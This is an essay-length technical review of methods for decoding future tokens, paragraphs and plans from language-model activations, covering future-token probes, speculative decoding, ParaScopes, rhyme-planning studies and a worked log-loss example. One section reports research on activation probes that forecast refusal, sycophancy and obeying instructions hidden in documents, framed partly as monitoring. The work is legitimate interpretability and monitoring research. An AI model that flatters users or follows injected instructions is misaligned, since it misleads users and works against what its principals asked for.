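Pal and colleagues set the pattern in 2023, when they tested how much a single activation of GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers, reveals about the next four tokens. They compared four decoders. Two were linear maps trained on 100,000 positions. One scored every token in the vocabulary directly, while the other predicted the final-layer activation at the future position, which GPT-J's output step then converted into a token. The remaining two decoders patched the activation into an unrelated prompt, either a stock phrase such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about" or a sequence of ten vectors that the researchers trained to bring out the future tokens.

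A prediction counted as correct if the decoder's top token matched GPT-J's at that position. The table gives each decoder's accuracy at its best layer on 1,000 test positions.

| Decoder | Next token | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned prompt | 97.0% | 48.4% | 43.7% | 46.9% |
| Stock phrase | 97.0% | 20.8% | 30.0% | 36.5% |
| Linear map to the final activation | 98.0% | 29.2% | 19.0% | 15.8% |
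| Linear map to the vocabulary | 85.7% | 27.5% | 19.4% | 14.7% |

For comparison, a bigram model, which predicts each token from the one before it using counts from 900,000 documents, got 20.1% on the second token. The learned prompt's accuracy was more than twice that. It did best with activations from the middle layers, whereas the next token was easiest to predict from the last layer. A single activation therefore carries some information about later tokens, but the 48% figure is partly due to the test's design.

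The study used only positions where GPT-J had correctly predicted the next token of the original text, which favours predictable passages. It also gave the two prompt-based decoders the true tokens in between, so a decoder predicting the fourth token received the activation and the first three tokens. This probably explains why the stock phrase improved with distance while the linear maps, which received only the activation, got worse. In the study's example, the activations after "Marty McFly from" lead to "Back to the Future", but a language model that has already been given "Back to the" hardly needs an activation to predict "Future". A baseline with the same prompt and true tokens but no copied activation would have shown how much the activation contributed. The bigram result covers only the second token, where the stock phrase beat it by less than one point.

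### What a match rewards

Counting matches has other problems that better test positions would not fix. Suppose the model continues a story with "the fox ran to the river". One decoder predicts "the owl ran to the river" and matches five of the six tokens. Another predicts "a fox dashed for the water" and matches two. Only the second names the right animal, but it scores lower because most tokens in a sentence are common words that would fit many other stories. A third decoder predicts "then the fox ran to the" and matches none, because the extra word at the start shifts the rest by one place.

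In the data that Pal and colleagues used, between 14.5% and 19% of the tokens to be predicted were punctuation. A decoder can score well on those without capturing what the text is about. Paraphrase lowers the score of a decoder that gets the meaning right, because probability is split among different wordings and the decoder will usually pick the wrong one.

Counting matches, like any accuracy score, also ignores probability. Pal and colleagues partly addressed this by reporting a second measure, surprisal, which is calculated from the probability GPT-J gives to the decoder's top token. If GPT-J gives "fox" a probability of 60% and "owl" 40%, a decoder that predicts "owl" has a surprisal of 1.32 bits, compared with 0.74 bits for one that predicts "fox". Surprisal therefore gives partial credit for a plausible but less likely token, but it still ignores the decoder's own probabilities.

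Averaging also hides how much easier some tokens are to predict than others. For the second token, the learned prompt was right 26% of the time when the model's confidence was below 30%, and 95% of the time when it was above 90%. An overall accuracy of 48% therefore depends as much on the proportion of easy tokens in the test set as on the decoder.

Later work has used the same tool for narrower questions. Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, studied the choice between "a" and "an", which depends on the sound of a word the model has not yet written. They trained linear maps on three small models to reproduce the model's whole distribution for the word after the article, without giving the maps the article as input. In late layers, the correct word was among the map's top five about 90% of the time, and much less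 often at randomly chosen positions. Both conditions kept only cases where the model's own top predictions were correct, so the difference between them is more informative than the 90% figure. Other researchers do not predict tokens at all. Jung and colleagues forecast story events, and Ustaomeroglu and colleagues plot shared information against distance.

### Speculative decoding compares distributions

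Engineers who speed up language models also count correct tokens, but their rule takes probability into account. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) introduced speculative decoding, in which a small draft model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass. Let p be the large model's distribution for a token and q the draft's. The draft samples a token x from q, and the large model accepts it with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)). After a rejection, the system discards the remaining guesses and draws a replacement from a distribution proportional to max(0, p − q).

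Suppose the large model gives 60% to "fox" and 40% to "owl", and the draft model gives each 50%. The draft model proposes "fox" half the time, and the large model always accepts it. It proposes "owl" the other half, and the large model accepts 80% of those proposals (0.4/0.5). So 50% of runs produce an accepted "fox", 40% produce an accepted "owl", and in the remaining 10% the system replaces a rejected "owl" with "fox". The output therefore matches the large model's 60/40 split exactly. A poor draft model slows the system down but never changes the distribution of its text.

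The acceptance rate follows directly:

Σ q(x) min(1, p(x)/q(x)) = Σ min(p(x), q(x)) = 1 − TV(p, q)

where TV is the total variation distance, which Bigelow and colleagues used to measure sampling error. The rate is 100% only when q equals p. The chance that two independent samples, one from each model, are the same token behaves quite differently:

| Draft's probability for "fox" | Samples match | Large model accepts |
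|---|---|---|
| 60% (the truth) | 52% | 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 90% |
| 99% | 59.8% | 61% |
| 100% | 60% | 60% |

Many draft models are activation decoders. *LK Losses* (Samarin, Krutikov and colleagues, 2026) describes the main designs. Medusa attaches several prediction heads to the large model's final layer, and each head guesses one later token independently of the others. EAGLE-3 is a small transformer that combines activations from several layers and guesses one token at a time. These draft models typically have 1% to 5% as many parameters as the large model, and their acceptance rates show how closely a small decoder can reproduce the large model's token distributions.

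An acceptance rate still can't replace a log loss. Both are best when the forecast is exactly right, but they rank imperfect forecasts differently. Samarin and colleagues fitted a single bell curve to a distribution with several peaks. The curve with the lowest KL divergence would have an acceptance rate of 50.2%, while the curve chosen to maximise acceptance reached 60.2%. Rare outcomes also barely affect the acceptance rate. If the model does something harmful 1% of the time and the draft gives that a probability of zero, acceptance falls by one percentage point while the expected log loss becomes infinite. By contrast, the error in the table's 50/50 draft lowers acceptance by ten percentage points but adds only 0.029 bits to the expected log loss.

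A low rate may also reflect the head's training rather than what the activations contain. Sharma (2026), in *TVP*, changed only the training loss and raised the average number of accepted tokens by 9.8% over ordinary cross-entropy.

Longer guesses bring back some of the trouble with counting. If each guess has the same acceptance rate α, Leviathan and colleagues show that a run with γ guesses produces an average of

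(1 − α^(γ+1)) / (1 − α)

tokens, including the one the large model always supplies itself. With five guesses, that is 3.69 tokens at an acceptance rate of 80% and 2.38 at 60%. In practice the rate is not constant, because a fifth guess only counts if the first four have survived, and this happens mostly in easy passages. A head can therefore look better at the fifth token than it is. *When Does Better Acceptance Pay?* (2026) corrects for this by sorting tokens into bands according to the entropy of the large model's distribution, then averaging the acceptance rates across the bands with the same weights for every draft.

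Under greedy decoding, the rule becomes exact matching again, since the large model accepts a guessed token only if it matches the large model's own top choice. Samragh, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Knows the Future*, used this kind of matching to check a model they had trained to fill in eight future tokens at once. The model wrote code and mathematics nearly five times faster than before, but ordinary chat only about two and a half times faster, probably because each token of code or mathematics is easier to predict.

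Averaging over tokens has the same weakness as before. A draft head that is perfect on nine common words but gives no probability to the right animal still has an average acceptance rate of 90%. Draft heads also receive the text so far, so the rate alone doesn't isolate the activation's contribution. Leviathan and colleagues drafted English–German translations with a bigram table, which has no access to activations, and its acceptance rate was about 20%. Training the same head with and without the activations would show what they add.

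### How ParaScopes arrived at five tokens

Exact matching doesn't work for whole paragraphs. In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) instead measured how much of the real paragraph a model needed to see to do as well as their decoders. They had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct generate roughly a million texts at a temperature of 0.3 and recorded its activations at the blank lines between paragraphs. They then used two decoders to try to recover the next paragraph from those activations.

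The continuation decoder needs no training. It runs the same model on a prompt containing only a blank line, replaces the activations there with the saved ones at every layer, and generates up to 128 tokens. The autoencoder decoder uses SONAR, a separate system that compresses text into a vector of 1,024 numbers and can turn such a vector back into text. A trained linear map predicts the next paragraph's SONAR vector from the activations, and SONAR turns that vector into text.

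For the baseline, the researchers gave the model the empty prompt plus the first K tokens of the real paragraph (K = 1, 5 or 10) and let it continue. They left out paragraphs where these tokens made up more than half of the text. They then used an embedding model to measure the cosine similarity between each output and the real paragraph.

| Source of the paragraph | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|
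| Empty prompt, nothing revealed | 0.20 |
| Continuation decoder | 0.43 |
| Empty prompt, five tokens revealed | 0.50 |
| Autoencoder decoder | 0.55 |
| The model again, with the full context | 0.82 |

Pochinkov and colleagues conclude that the activations hold information equivalent to five or more tokens of future text. This figure is a revealed-token equivalent, the number of revealed tokens, K, at which the baseline scores the same as the decoder. Only the autoencoder decoder exceeds five. The continuation decoder falls short, and the gap widens with a different embedding model, where it scores 0.33 and the five-token baseline scores 0.44.

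The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini grade the paragraphs on a rubric, and the equivalent then depends on which grade one looks at:

| What the paragraph shares with the real one | Autoencoder decoder | Continuation decoder | Baseline | Equivalent for the autoencoder decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A related subject or closer | 76% | 43% | 51% (ten tokens) | More than ten |
| At least basic details | 57% | 52% | 55% (five tokens) | About five |
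| At least moderate details | 3% | 15% | 17% (five tokens) | Fewer than five |

All three rows describe the same decoder on the same model. It usually gets the general subject right but almost never the particulars. The first few words of a paragraph often contain a particular name or number but may leave the subject open, so no single number of tokens can describe how well the decoder does on both the subject and the particulars.

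### What a revealed token is worth

Tokens carry very unequal amounts of information. In one example sentence from Leviathan and colleagues, a draft model with 6 million parameters supplied about 29 of the 38 tokens, and a model sixteen times its size supplied the rest.

Suppose a model writes about eight equally common animals, two in each of four habitats, and its stories begin like "In the forest lived a red fox" or "In the forest lived a wise owl". A reader who sees only the story starts with 3 bits of uncertainty about the animal. "In" and "the" don't change that, "forest" reduces it to 1 bit, "lived" and "a" leave it at 1 bit, and the adjective removes the last bit before the animal appears. If we score decoders by how many tokens a reader needs to match their loss, a decoder with a loss of 2.9 bits and one with a loss of 1.1 bits both fall between two and three tokens, even though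 the first recovers only 0.1 of the 2 bits that "forest" provides and the second recovers 1.9.

A more serious problem in *ParaScopes* is that the baseline lacks the prompt. The activation at a blank line can summarise everything the model has processed, including the user's request, which in these data named the type of text, its title and the topics it should cover. A decoder that recovered only the title would produce a paragraph on the right subject, while the baseline would have to infer the subject from a few opening words. When the model has the full context, it scores 0.82 with no tokens revealed (last row of the cosine table), so neither decoder matches that baseline even before it sees a token.

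The empty prompt shows that the subject matter came through the activation, since the continuation decoder had no other source. But it can't show that the activation contains anything about the next paragraph that the request did not already state. The same ambiguity affects an experiment on timing, in which Pochinkov and colleagues asked Gemma-2-9B for two paragraphs on two unrelated topics. They decoded activations from different positions and compared the results with the second paragraph. The average similarity was 0.12 before the blank line, 0.48 at the blank line and 0.65 after it. They describe the model as relatively myopic, which may well be right about where the information is stored, but anyone who had read the request could have named the second topic from the start.

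The revealed tokens are also part of the paragraph used to score the outputs. If a paragraph has twenty tokens and the baseline receives ten, it could copy those ten, write nonsense afterwards and still resemble the original, whereas the decoder has to forecast all twenty. Embedding models increase this advantage because they tend to give extra weight to the opening of a text, as Pochinkov and colleagues acknowledge.

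Finally, the baseline's score levels off as the model sees more tokens. Pochinkov and colleagues found that showing the model 20 tokens worked about as well as showing it 100. Near that plateau, a small change in score corresponds to a large change in K. Suppose the cosine score rises along an exponential curve, from 0.20 with no tokens through 0.50 with five, and levels off at 0.82. A decoder that improved from 0.53 to 0.55 would gain about half a token, while one that improved from 0.78 to 0.80 would gain about five. The larger token gain may not mean that the second decoder improved more. Cosine similarity is also an improper score, so part of any gain may come from writing a more typical paragraph.

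### A choice made at token six

The most serious problem with counting tokens is that the revealed tokens show the results of random choices the model had not yet made when the researcher took the activation. Even a perfect baseline and a perfect score would not fix this.

Suppose the prompt asks for a story set in a forest, and the model always begins "In the forest lived a". The sixth token is "red" or "wise" with equal probability, "red" always leads to a fox, and "wise" always leads to an owl. At the end of the prompt, a perfect decoder forecasts 50% for each animal and has a loss of 1 bit. A reader who has seen five tokens and knows the odds also has a loss of 1 bit. A reader who has seen six has no loss, because the sixth token determines the animal. No decoder can match that reader using the activation at the end of the prompt, because the model has not yet sampled the sixth token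 at that point.

The perfect decoder is therefore worth at most five tokens. If the model began its stories with "A red" or "A wise" instead, the choice would come at the second token, and an equally perfect decoder would be worth at most one token. If the model wrote fifty fixed words of scenery first, the decoder could be worth fifty tokens or more. The decoder's forecast and loss are the same in all three cases, and only the position of the random choice differs.

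In general, for a reader with the full context and unlimited computing power, the lowest possible loss after K tokens is

H(Z | c, Y₁, …, Y_K) = H(Z|c) − I(Z; Y₁, …, Y_K | c)

The mutual information on the right is the information about the outcome that the sampled tokens add to the context. A decoder's entropy limit is H(Z|c), so it cannot obtain any of this added information. Comparing a decoder with a reader who has seen K tokens therefore penalises the decoder for not knowing the results of future draws.

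A low temperature reduces this problem. A 60/40 split between two tokens becomes 79/21 at a temperature of 0.3, which lowers the entropy from 0.97 to 0.73 bits. But an even split stays even at any temperature above zero, and small differences early in a paragraph can still lead to different content. When Llama rewrote paragraphs from the same full context, only 79% of the new versions shared at least moderate details with the originals. A decoder that sampled one paragraph from the model's exact distribution should do no better than that.

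The cosine scores can be rescaled to allow for this, with the empty prompt at 0% and the model's own second attempt at 100%. On this scale, the autoencoder decoder scores 56% and the continuation decoder scores 37%. These percentages still come from an improper score and a baseline without the prompt, but they compare each decoder with a score it could in principle achieve.

### A case for the measure, and a repair

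Revealed-token equivalents are popular for good reasons. Few people know whether a cosine similarity of 0.55 is high, but anyone can imagine guessing the rest of a paragraph from its first five words. The measure needs no list of outcomes, so it works for open-ended text. It also partly corrects for a lenient judge, because the same judge grades the decoder and the baseline. If the model uses greedy decoding, the revealed tokens disclose no random choices, so the most serious objection no longer applies. Comparing two layers of one model on the same paragraphs, with the same baseline, can also be informative even if the number of tokens has no absolute meaning.

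Three changes would keep most of these advantages. The baseline should receive the prompt and earlier text that the activation depends on. The results should be presented as a curve of loss in bits against K rather than a single number of tokens. The score should cover only the unseen part of the continuation.

It is better to use the same outcome at every point on the curve, for both the decoder and the baseline, and to choose one that appears after the largest K. With up to twenty revealed tokens, for example, the outcome could be the subject of the text from the twenty-first token on. If the outcome were instead "whatever comes after token K", it would differ at every point, and a falling curve might only mean that later text is easier to predict.

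In a variant of the earlier example with eight animals in four habitats, the prompt determines the habitat, but so indirectly that a text-only reader can only narrow it down to two. The activation makes the habitat clear. The sixth token is still a choice between the two animals that live there, each equally likely, and the animal itself appears at the seventh. The table shows each reader's loss in bits.

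| True tokens shown | No prompt | Prompt | Prompt and activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The difference between the last two columns is the plan information that remains after K tokens. It starts at 1 bit and falls to zero at the third token, when the story names the habitat. A fair summary is that the activation adds 1 bit, which the text reveals by its third token. Compared with the reader who has no prompt, the activation would appear to add 2 bits, but the prompt already supplied one of them. Every column falls by the same bit at the sixth token because of the model's random choice, so that drop doesn't count for or against the activation.

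The curve takes little compute to produce, because one rollout supplies both the revealed tokens and the outcome. A researcher can then compute the loss at every K without sampling more text. The two readers need training on partial continuations as well as bare prompts. Otherwise, the text-only reader may handle the revealed tokens badly and make the activation look useful at values of K where it isn't. Plotting the entropy limit at each K takes more compute because it requires new continuations from every partial text, as in Forking Paths Analysis, but a few values of K would be enough to show where the large random choices occur.

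Deleting the first twenty tokens from every output would not work for decoders that write paragraphs, because a decoder that begins with a longer introduction may reach the same content ten tokens later. Instead, a judge can label the unseen part of the real paragraph, for example by choosing its subject from a fixed list, and a reader can turn the decoder's text into probabilities for those labels. Subjects and details would need separate curves, since the *ParaScopes* decoder that did well on subjects did badly on details.

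## When forecast skill is evidence of a plan

In the last example, the activation made the habitat clear when the prompt alone did not. Whether this means the model had planned a story set in the forest depends partly on what counts as a plan, and researchers use the word in two ways.

### Two definitions of planning

Dong and colleagues count a model as planning if its activations at the end of a prompt encode attributes of the response it has not yet written, and they treat a successful probe as evidence of this. *ParaScopes* applies much the same standard to paragraphs.

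Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, require more for planning. The model must have a representation of a future word or concept that causes it to write that word later, beyond the next token (forward planning). The same representation must also cause the model to write earlier words that prepare for the later one (backward planning).

Hanna and Ameisen's simplest example is the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", which calls for "an accountant". A model that already represents "accountant" can use that representation to choose "an" over the more common "a". They looked for such representations in the Qwen-3 models using transcoders, which re-express part of each layer's computation as a large set of features, most of them inactive on any given text. Features for the planned word were active before the article. Setting them to zero made a correct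 "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely where the model had got the article wrong. Neither change had much effect when the right article was "a", probably because the models favour "a" by default.

By contrast, a model given "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. This meets the first condition but not the second, because the model would write the intervening word, "is", whatever the capital was.

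The argument for the stricter definition is that a model's continuation can be predictable even if the model hasn't prepared for it. A probe could forecast many tokens of the sequence 0, 2, 4, 6, but a model doesn't need to work back from a goal to continue it. Probes can also decode information that the model never uses.

The looser definition also suits someone who wants a warning of a harmful answer, since they need a good forecast whether or not the model prepares for that answer. The definition applies to any outcome, while backward planning can only show up where earlier words have to accommodate a later one. Hanna and Ameisen quote a story in which "a small, curious fox" appears. Many other animals are small and curious, so a model could select "fox" before writing anything and still fail the second condition, because the earlier words didn't have to change to fit it.

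Neither definition requires a single certain outcome. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku that found features for both "rabbit" and "habit" active before the model wrote the second line of a couplet. Suppressing "rabbit" produced a line that ended in "habit". A forecast that splits 60/40 between two words is therefore compatible with a plan.

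### Good forecasts without a plan

A decoder can forecast well for at least three reasons that involve no plan in the stricter sense. The simplest is that the activation encodes the topic, which a text-only reader can partly account for. If an activation encodes "forest", a decoder can predict that a fox is more likely to appear than a whale, even if the model uses that information only to choose the next word.

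A decoder can also forecast well without detecting a plan when the next token nearly determines what follows. For example, "red" might always lead to a fox and "wise" to an owl. The final-layer activation must encode the probability of each adjective, so a decoder that has learned the pairing can forecast each animal's probability perfectly, even if the model represents neither animal until it has written the adjective.

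The link can be much less obvious than that. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model complied with a request in 70% of continuations after opening with "Okay, so I need to", and in 40% after "Alright, so I need to". Each figure comes from ten continuations, so the gap could be chance. If the gap is real, the probability of "Okay" helps forecast compliance, and checking that the first token doesn't reveal the outcome would not catch this. It would be better to give the baseline the model's own next-token probabilities and see whether the activation still improves the forecast.

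Finally, features that help with the next token may also happen to predict later text. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) calls this explanation "breadcrumbs" and the alternative "pre-caching", in which the model learns to compute features irrelevant to the next token because they will be useful later.

To separate the two, they compared ordinary training with "myopic" training. In ordinary training, errors at later tokens also adjust the computation at earlier positions, because later positions attend to earlier ones. Myopic training blocks those adjustments, so each position learns only to predict its own next token, and any help it gives to later positions is a by-product. The difference in loss between the two kinds of training measures how much pre-caching helps.

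In one version of an artificial task that rewards storing a calculation for later, the loss was 0.003 with ordinary training and 1.03 with myopic training, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero. Pre-caching therefore happens when a task requires it. On ordinary text, a small GPT-2 model had a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A model that could use only the current token had a loss of 5.33, so myopic training kept 94% of the benefit of seeing earlier text, and most of what the GPT-2 model carried forward could have been breadcrumbs.

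Wu and colleagues found that pre-caching became more important in larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters. Those models had already had ordinary training before the myopic training began, which makes the size of the gap harder to interpret.

Pre-caching differs from planning in the stricter sense. In the artificial task, the stored calculation doesn't affect the model's current output, so it can't shape what comes before the goal. Conversely, a feature for "accountant" immediately helps the model choose "an". Myopic training could therefore produce this feature, which would count as a breadcrumb even though it meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions.

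*Before the Choice* (2026) lists another possibility, that the decoder has learned to reconstruct the future property itself, and notes that several of these mechanisms can operate at once. Observing the activations more closely may not show which ones are at work, so researchers change the activations and look at what the model writes.

### Swapping the animal in a story

Hanna and Ameisen did this for the animal stories Dong and colleagues used. They gave models the first sentence of a story and asked for a second that introduces an animal. Their probes on Llama-3 8B reached F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7 at nearly every layer, close to the original result. They then paired each prompt with one that had led to a different animal and copied the second prompt's final activations into the first at all layers.

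The model switched to the second prompt's animal in fewer than 10% of cases, and in most cases the animal did not change. So the probes could decode something about the animal from a position that had little effect on which animal the model produced.

This doesn't rule out a plan elsewhere, because the swap replaced only the last token's activations and the model could still attend to every earlier token of the original prompt. Hanna and Ameisen accept that several features may jointly determine the animal, in which case an intervention would have to change all of them. They still think planning is unlikely here, because so little in the sentences prepares for a particular animal.

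### Two studies of rhyme

Rhyming couplets are a better test because the first line determines what the last word of the second line must rhyme with. *Where's the Plan?* (May 2026) studied them in models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters.

On ordinary text, its probes got worse at predicting tokens further ahead, and at eight tokens they did no better than a unigram baseline, which uses only token frequencies. In couplets, the rhyme word came eight tokens after the line break on average, but probes at the line break predicted it far better than they predicted ordinary text at that distance. The researchers also compared probes at the line break with probes one token later. The line-break probes did clearly better in the largest model of every family, and in Gemma-3 their advantage grew from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion.

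They then tested whether the models used this information. They took two versions of a first line, for example ending in "fright" and "fear", and copied the activation at the line break from one run into the other. When they patched layer 33 in Gemma-3-27B, 63% of the new second lines rhymed with the other word (95% interval 48% to 78%). In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the rate was near zero at every layer, even though probes could decode the rhyme there.

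The 63% is a rough figure because it comes from only five pairs of first lines. But the contrast between models is large, and a steering experiment with much more data showed the same pattern. In Gemma-3-27B, the researchers traced most of the effect to five attention heads, which carry information from the last word of the line to the line break.

Copying the activation at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in most models of 3 billion parameters or more. This is weaker evidence of a plan, since the second line must rhyme with that word. In an early layer, the swap amounts to editing the prompt. A model that did not use the rhyme until it reached the final word of the second line, and then attended back to the first, would respond in the same way.

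To find out whether the model prepares for the rhyme, one has to look at the words before it in the second line. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) did this in *What's the plan?* for 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged the activations for first lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added 1.5 times the difference to the activation of a single token at the end of a new first line. Then they sampled second lines. In one example, the first line ended in "wing", and without steering Gemma2 9B continued "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards words that rhyme with "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

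The wording changed well before the rhyme. To test whether the new words led up to it, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word of the second line, then had the model fill in that word again. All 23 models still produced the original rhyme sound more often than chance, even though nothing in the remaining text showed that a rhyme was needed. Lines written under steering led to their new rhyme at a similar rate.

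The two studies largely agree on the facts but differ in what they measured and what they call a plan. Both found that interventions on the last word work in many models. Maar and colleagues found a strong effect at the line break only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, and *Where's the Plan?* did not test Gemma 2. *Where's the Plan?* counted only the final rhyme, and describes the other models as relying on the rhyme word throughout. Maar and colleagues see planning in all the models because the interventions also change the words before the final rhyme.

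Both descriptions can be true of the same model. It could attend to the rhyme word at each step and favour words that make a rhyme easier, without ever storing a plan at the line break. The failed swaps therefore show that the information isn't at the line break, but they are weak evidence about whether the model prepares for the rhyme.

The evidence of preparation isn't conclusive either. Words such as "night", "light" and "bright" are related in meaning as well as sound, so steering may partly have changed what the line was about. Hanna and Ameisen's results for the Qwen-3 models were also less favourable. Steering moved the largest model they tested to a new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the new wording made that rhyme no more likely than the old wording did. They kept the steering on during this test, which may have left little room for the wording to have an effect.

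The answer can also vary from task to task within one model. Nainani and colleagues say a model improvises when a feature for a future word has no effect until just before the model writes that word. Gemma-2-2B improvised the rhyme "habit". Of 60 programming problems the model solved, their method classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and was inconclusive on the other 36.

### Detecting a behaviour and predicting it

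Researchers often find a direction in the activations by comparing responses that show a behaviour, such as refusal, with responses that do not. Kortukov and colleagues argue that this method finds "detection features", which respond to behaviour already present in the text, and that a decoder built to forecast behaviour needs "prediction features".

They tested four reasoning models on six behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy and obeying instructions hidden in a document. After each sentence of a response, they sampled ten continuations and recorded how often the behaviour followed. They trained one linear probe to predict these frequencies from activations throughout the response. They trained a second probe of the same kind only on activations from the final answers, where the behaviour had already occurred.

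The first probe correctly predicted whether the behaviour was more likely than not in 64% to 91% of cases. Its average error was typically 10 to 20 percentage points for free-form answers and 20 to 30 for multiple-choice questions. Part of this error comes from noise in the labels. If the true probability is 50%, even a perfect forecast will differ from the frequency in ten samples by 12 points on average. The second probe's forecasts were worse for every behaviour, but the gap was smaller in the last third of the reasoning and disappeared in the final answer.

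Kortukov and colleagues conclude that models represent past and future behaviour differently. They may be right, but the second probe was also tested on a kind of text that was not in its training data, and this alone could make it perform worse. Under either explanation, a forecaster should be trained on activations that come before the behaviour.

The paper also describes prediction features as capturing the model's intentions, but its main application doesn't test this. The method generates several candidates for each sentence and keeps the one whose activations give the highest or lowest forecast. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, this changed the rate of choosing short-term rewards from 46% to 5% or 89%, depending on the direction of selection. Because the method selects text without altering the activations, the result shows that the forecasts are useful, but not that the model uses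 the same information to choose its words.

### Forecasting the effect of a change

Most of these experiments measure decoding and intervention separately. Jung and colleagues deliberately keep the two apart, because one can succeed without the other. A single test can combine them by asking the decoder to forecast what an intervention will do:

1. Sample rollouts from a context and record the decoder's forecast, q(Z|h).
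2. Change the activation from h to h′, and record the new forecast, q(Z|h′).
3. Sample new rollouts from the model with h′ in place.
4. Score both forecasts on the new rollouts.

The old forecast serves as the baseline, since it is what someone would predict who thought the change would have no effect. The decoder's gain is

gain = E[log₂ q(Z|h′) − log₂ q(Z|h)]

where the average is over the new rollouts. Suppose a model writes about a fox 60% of the time and an owl otherwise, and the decoder has this exactly right. The table shows four possible results of changing the activation.

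| New forecast for a fox | New rate of foxes | Loss of new forecast (bits) | Loss of old forecast (bits) | Gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% | 0.732 | 1.205 | 0.473 |
| 25% | 60% | 1.366 | 0.971 | −0.395 |
| 60% | 20% | 1.205 | 1.205 | 0 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.971 | 0.971 | 0 |

In the first row, the decoder has read something that affects the outcome, and has predicted the size of the effect well.

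In the second, the decoder forecasts a change that doesn't occur. A probe at the line break in Qwen3-32B would probably fail this way, forecasting the new rhyme while the model kept producing the old one. Such a decoder may still forecast unaltered runs very well, and a monitor could continue to use it. But the result counts against the claim that the model relies on a plan at that position. It doesn't exclude a plan at another position, or copies of it at several, so a stronger test would change the information everywhere the decoder can read it.

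In the third row, only the decoder fails. The activation influences the animal, so a plan may well exist, but the decoder has missed the part of the activation responsible. We can't conclude anything about the plan or the decoder from the fourth row, because the change may not have affected anything relevant.

The choice of intervention can make the test too easy or too hard. If researchers move the activation along the probe's own weights, the forecast will change, so it is better to copy activations from another context or derive the change from separate data. A very large change may also break the text. Nainani and colleagues label such cases "can't say", because the planned word's absence from nonsense is not evidence of a plan. As a useful control, *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) scales the steering to the size of natural differences between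 the model's activations.

The old forecast can also be too weak a baseline. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) predicts how steering one behaviour will affect others before any steering takes place. It found that the size of an effect depends largely on which behaviour is affected, while its direction depends on the specific pair of steered and affected behaviours. A decoder could therefore score well by learning that some outcomes are easy to shift. Comparing the decoder with a baseline that predicts the average shift for the same outcome in other contexts would correct for this. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) aims to predict only whether a steering attempt will succeed, before the model has written its full response.

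A positive gain shows that the activation influences the outcome, which meets only the first of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions. For the second, researchers should check that the decoder also forecasts the words leading up to the outcome, and that those words make the outcome more likely. They also need to rule out that changing the activation only altered the next word, which then determined the rest.

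Maar and colleagues ran a check of this kind on Gemma3 27B. They asked the model how many keys are left if 4 out of 7 are lost, and started its answer with "Now there", which it normally completes with "are 3". When they steered it towards the answer 1, it wrote "is" in 93% of samples and "1" in 58%. When they inserted "is" without steering, it never wrote "1". The steering had therefore changed the model's answer as well as its verb. The effect was unusually strong on this prompt. Across the test questions, steering turned a 3 into a 1 only 9% of the time, and it never turned a 1 into a 3.

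## A full measurement worked through with numbers

An intervention test is easier to interpret once the decoder's ordinary forecasts have been scored. The example below works through that scoring from design to report. All its numbers are invented, and most are simple enough to check by hand.

### Three prompts, three animals

A researcher uses three story prompts equally often. The outcome Z is the animal the story is about, which is a fox, a dog or an owl. The first prompt leads to a fox 80% of the time and to a dog or an owl 10% of the time each. For the second prompt, the 80% animal is the dog, and for the third it is the owl, with the other two animals again at 10% each. The researcher samples at temperature 1 and takes the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything.

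Every forecaster in the table except the base rate gives the highest probability to the right animal for each prompt and splits the rest equally between the other two. The text-only reader, for example, gives the right animal 0.6 and the others 0.2 each, so its loss is 0.8 × 0.737 + 0.2 × 2.322 = 1.054 bits.

| Forecaster | Probability of the favourite | Accuracy | Log loss (bits) | Gain over base rate (bits) | Share of predictable information |
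|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.33 | 33% | 1.585 | 0 | 0% |
| Text-only reader | 0.60 | 80% | 1.054 | 0.531 | 80% |
| Activation decoder | 0.70 | 80% | 0.959 | 0.626 | 94% |
| Text and activation | 0.75 | 80% | 0.932 | 0.653 | 98% |
| True probabilities | 0.80 | 80% | 0.922 | 0.663 | 100% |
| Overconfident decoder | 0.98 | 80% | 1.352 | 0.233 | 35% |

The base rate's loss is log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits, which is the uncertainty of someone who doesn't know which prompt the model received. Knowing the prompt and the model's exact probabilities reduces this uncertainty to 0.922 bits, the entropy limit. So 0.663 bits (42%) are predictable, and the remaining 0.922 bits (58%) come from sampling that has not happened yet.

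The activation decoder is only 0.037 bits above the limit, so a larger decoder or a better layer could improve it by at most that much. Its 94% share fairly describes how well it forecasts, but shows little about what the activation itself contributes, because the text-only reader already gets 80%.

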